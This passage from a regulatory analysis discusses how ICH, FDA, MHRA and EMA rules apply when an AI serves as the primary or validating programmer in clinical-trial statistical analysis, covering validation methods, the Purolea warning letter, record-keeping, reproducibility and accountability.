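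The rules also limit what an AI may see. Sponsors must protect participants' data from unauthorised disclosure and keep treatment assignments hidden until unblinding. An agent that can open the whole study folder might read the treatment codes months too early, whether it is the primary or validating programmer.

FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the US edition of an older ICH guideline, contains little on software beyond that it should be reliable and that documentation of appropriate testing should be available. The guideline leaves the procedural steps to the sponsor and does not mention writing a second program to check the first. It assumes that a suitably qualified and experienced statistician is responsible for all the statistical work. That statistician need not write any code, but an AI could hardly take over the responsibility.

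MHRA, the UK regulator, is more specific. Its *Good Clinical Practice Guide* (2012), which the industry calls the grey book, lists acceptable ways to validate statistical programs. As Gamble and colleagues reproduce the list, it contains:

1. independent programming and a comparison of the outputs
2. detailed checks of the output against raw data or listings, combined with a review of the code
3. the use of code or macros that someone has already validated
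4. checking and keeping the logs from the statistical software
5. checks on new variables and datasets derived from the final data
6. a review of any formulas in spreadsheets used for the analysis.

Double programming is one of the six options MHRA lists. Code review appears only in combination with checks against the data, so a person who only reads an AI's program does less than MHRA describes. The options also differ greatly in how well they catch errors. For example, a program that wrongly drops participants on a boundary can still run with a clean log, so checking the log would miss the error. A sponsor still has to choose a method that could catch the errors it is worried about.

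### Does anyone require a second programmer?

None of these texts requires a second programmer. Gamble and colleagues also looked through the regulatory guidance and found no recommendation or regulation specific to validating statistical programs.

The texts also don't require the validator to be human. ICH does set conditions on who carries out other checks. Auditors should be individuals who are independent of the trial they audit, and the people who monitor a trial site should have no part in its clinical work. The section on statistical programming sets no such conditions. An AI can therefore be the primary or the validating programmer if the quality control is appropriate and the sponsor documents it. The wording might also allow two copies of one AI to fill both roles, but the sponsor would struggle to defend the check as appropriate if the copies shared most of their errors.

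A company's own procedures may be stricter than the regulators' texts. If the procedures require a second person to program each efficacy table, the company has to change them before an AI can take that person's place. ICH expects sponsors to act when their staff depart from standard operating procedures, even if the new method works better.

The legal force of these texts varies. FDA publishes E9 as guidance that does not bind the agency or the public. According to MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines guidance on quality and risk proportionality*, UK regulations adopt the principles of good clinical practice from E6, which makes them a legal requirement. E6's section on statistical programming is in an annex, outside the principles, but it is the obvious place to look for what the principles mean for a programmer's work.

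### EMA on AI in trial analysis

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) goes further than ICH on AI. Its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) treats AI models that transform, analyse or interpret trial data as part of the statistical analysis. In a late-stage trial, the sponsor should freeze these models and the data processing before unblinding and document them in the statistical analysis plan. If the sponsor makes an unplanned change to either after opening the data, EMA considers the results post hoc and unsuitable as confirmatory evidence. It does not accept models that keep learning during a pivotal trial.

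EMA seems to have had predictive models in mind, since most of its technical advice concerns training data and measures of predictive performance. It does not discuss AI-written analysis code in the paper, so sponsors can't be sure whether the paper covers such code, much as with FDA's draft guidance.

A cautious sponsor could have the AI finish its work before unblinding. The programmers would develop both programs on the trial's data with made-up treatment codes, save them, and run them unchanged when the real codes arrive. If someone later finds a programming error, the team can correct the program to follow the SAP and keep the old and new versions with the reason for the change. This precaution matters most when the AI is the primary programmer, because changing its program then alters the submitted results rather than only the check on them.

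EMA's expectations for commercial models would be harder to meet. When a model has a high regulatory impact, for example because it affects the primary endpoint of a late-stage trial, EMA expects the model's maker to have supplied technical details through a qualification procedure for that specific use. Without qualification, EMA may ask for the full architecture, development logs and training data, which a sponsor using Claude or ChatGPT does not have. If EMA applied this to AI-written code, using a commercial model as the primary programmer for the main efficacy table would be impractical. EMA always recommends contacting regulators when the impact may be high.

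The one precedent for AI-assisted trial evidence is AIM-NASH, a tool that helps pathologists judge the severity of a liver disease from biopsy scans. EMA's *Artificial intelligence* page explains that the agency now accepts evidence from the tool, which a human pathologist supervises. It was the first time EMA accepted data generated with an AI tool's help as scientifically valid. EMA can therefore accept AI under expert supervision, but reading a scan is too different from writing a program for this case to settle how much supervision a programmer's AI would need.

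EMA (2026) plans more specific guidance on AI in clinical development, starting with a concept paper. At a later meeting, the chairs of EMA's group for industry confirmed that the concept paper would go to public consultation and invited companies to suggest priorities beforehand. A good suggestion would be to clarify whether AI-written code counts as a model. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would require EMA to write guidance on AI in clinical trials, among other areas.

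### The ten principles from FDA and EMA

In January 2026, FDA and EMA issued ten joint principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence about drugs. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) gives each in a sentence or two. Five are general: AI should be human-centric, comply with legal and technical standards, draw on expertise from several fields, follow good practice in model design, and come with clear information for its users. The other five have practical consequences for a pair of programmers:

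- **Risk-based approach.** The amount of validation and oversight should fit the context of use and the model risk.
- **Clear context of use.** The sponsor defines the AI's role, such as writing a validating program that never supplies a submitted value.
- **Data governance and documentation.** Someone outside the team should be able to trace and verify each processing step and analytical decision, such as whether a zero dose counts as treatment.
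- **Risk-based performance assessment.** The assessment covers the complete system, including how people and the AI interact, as FDA's draft guidance also recommends.
- **Life-cycle management.** The sponsor monitors the AI on a schedule and re-evaluates it from time to time.

The agencies mention neither double programming nor a human validator, and their principles are too general to favor one pairing over another. The principles are not legally binding, but the law firm Osborne Clarke predicts in *Life Sciences and Healthcare* that they will increasingly shape what both agencies expect from companies that use AI in submissions.

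### A warning letter about AI-written documents

FDA has come closest to requiring human approval of AI's work in a drug manufacturing case. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is the agency's 2 April warning letter to a Michigan maker of homeopathic products. Inspectors had found insects and filth in the plant, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes.

The company told the inspectors that it used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and production records that would comply with FDA requirements. It had also sold its products without first validating the manufacturing process. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company said it had not known validation was required because its AI agent had never mentioned it. FDA cited the company for failing to review the AI-generated documents. If production resumes, an authorised person from the company's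 quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the letter as the first time FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting its manufacturing obligations. Michael Davis, acting director of FDA's drug centre, CDER, then said more generally that AI is a legitimate aid, but that an expert from the quality unit must review and authorise its output before anyone acts on it. He said FDA would treat substituting AI for expert judgment as a violation. The National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes him from the trade publication Inside Health Policy.

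Both the letter and Davis's statement rest on US manufacturing rules, which make a quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications. Those rules do not govern the analysis of a clinical trial, so neither requires a sponsor to have a person clear an AI-written program. Purolea was also an extreme case, with far worse problems than its use of AI. But FDA could easily apply the same reasoning to a sponsor that submitted an AI's work unread, and it would probably be no more willing to accept "the AI didn't tell us" as an excuse.

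In trial programming, the specification is the closest parallel to Purolea's documents, since both programmers follow it. So when an AI rewrites a derivation rule, as in Liu and Ci's system, a statistician should approve the new wording before either programmer uses it.

It is less obvious what clearing a program would involve. The National Law Review raises the question of how much review FDA requires and suggests that less might be enough for a tool with proven reliability, but FDA has not said so. A person who writes a blind second program tests the AI's results far more thoroughly than someone who reads the AI's code, but may never open that code. Taken literally, FDA's wording means somebody should read it as well.

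When a human is the primary programmer and an AI validates, the company relies on the AI's output, because it releases the table when the AI's values match the human's. A person should therefore review the comparison and authorise the release, instead of letting a clean report trigger it automatically. If AI systems write both programs and matching results pass without human review, the arrangement plainly falls short of what FDA asked of Purolea.

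### The records each arrangement needs

ICH's section on statistical programming covers programs and validation records but does not mention prompts or model versions. A sponsor should keep them anyway, for reasons that depend on the AI's role:

| Record | AI primary, human validates | Human primary, AI validates |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Identify the AI that drafted the submitted program | Show whether the AI that did the check is the one the company tested |
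| Prompts and input files | Help explain choices in the submitted program | Help show that the validation was blind |
| Specification version | Shows which rules both programs followed | The same |
| AI's program | Source of the submitted results, kept with the first draft and all human edits | Validation record, kept with every earlier attempt |
| Human's program | Validation record | Source of the submitted results |
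| First comparison | Shows which AI errors the human exposed | Shows which human errors the AI exposed, and its false alarms |
| Cause of each mismatch | Shows whether the AI, the human, the specification or the data was at fault | The same |
| Approvals | Names the person responsible for the AI's program, the human validator and the statistician | Names the primary programmer, the person responsible for the AI's check and the statistician |

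If AI systems write both programs, the sponsor needs a separate set of AI records for each program and logs showing that the two sessions exchanged no information.

Suppose an inspector asks, two years after a trial, why a participant's treatment began on 10 March when the dosing record starts on 3 March. The first comparison shows that the two programs gave different dates. The mismatch record names the cause, an unclear rule about zero doses, and the statistician who settled it. The next version of the specification contains the new rule, and the final programs apply it. If the team had kept only the last comparison, the inspector would see two matching dates with no explanation.

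Records can easily lose the edits a human makes to an AI's draft. At GSK, for example, the primary programmer corrects the AI's draft until it works. If the company keeps only the finished program, it can't later tell whether an error came from the AI or from the programmer's corrections, and its figures on the AI's accuracy will be unreliable.

ICH also expects access to computerised systems to be attributable to an individual. An AI working under a shared account would leave a record without any individual's name, so each AI account needs a named person responsible for it. Prompts that contain participants' data need the same protection as the datasets. The sponsor should also save prompts on its own systems, since an AI provider may delete old conversations.

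### Running a program again and writing it again

A saved program gives the same results every time if the data, the software versions and the settings stay the same. If a method draws random numbers, for example to fill in missing values, the team must also save the seed, the number that starts the random sequence.

The AI may write a different program each time it is given the same prompt, because a language model usually picks each piece of text partly by chance. In the eye-disease study, for example, runs that started from the same description did not all include the same number of eyes. Settings that reduce the randomness help, but the provider may still change the system or withdraw the model.

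An AI may be unable to reproduce a program word for word, but neither could a human programmer. ICH wants sponsors to be able to trace an output to the program that produced it, and does not expect them to be able to write that program again from scratch. Sponsors therefore need to keep the program itself to make the result reproducible. The prompt helps to explain the result, but is not enough on its own to reproduce it.

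The exception is a program that calls a language model each time it runs, perhaps to sort doctors' free-text notes into categories. Its results may change between runs even if the code stays the same. The team can avoid this by saving the model's answers as a dataset, having a person check them, and having the program read the saved answers in later runs. Here the model itself transforms trial data, so EMA's advice to freeze the model before unblinding clearly applies.

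When the AI is the validator, its programs may vary between attempts, so a team could keep requesting new ones until one agrees with the primary output, then file only that one. The team would then have selected the program for agreement, even if the AI never saw the primary values. The sponsor should therefore count the first complete program as the validation and record the reason for any later attempt.

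### Who answers for an error

The sponsor answers to the regulator, whichever programmer made the error. ICH makes the sponsor responsible for quality control, and EMA makes it responsible for ensuring that all algorithms, models and data processing are fit for purpose. FDA told Purolea that a manufacturer is responsible for the quality of its drugs even when a contractor makes them. That rule too comes from manufacturing, but a sponsor could hardly expect more leniency for a mistake by software it chose. The National Law Review notes that manufacturers might sue AI developers who misrepresent what their tools can do. A successful claim could recover money, but it would not transfer the sponsor's duties to the developer.

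Duties within the company are easiest to assign when the AI is the primary programmer, because the person directing it is responsible for the program and the human validator is responsible for the check.

When a human is the primary programmer and an AI validates, there may be no second person involved. The primary programmer could start the AI, read the comparison and approve the validation of their own work. None of the trial rules described here expressly forbids this, but it gives control over the check to the person with the most reason to want a match. Someone else should choose the AI's input files, run it and sign for the validation. This adds some work, but far less than writing a second program would.

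Each person who signs should also state what they did. Writing a second program without seeing the first is a very different check from reading the code, and a box marked "validated" doesn't show which one they did.

A shared error, such as a missing dose condition, can reach the regulator even when everyone has followed procedure and signed off carefully. The sponsor still has to correct the submission. If its records are complete, it can find the other datasets and tables that used the wrong start date, and check whether the same model and prompt produced similar programs in its other trials.
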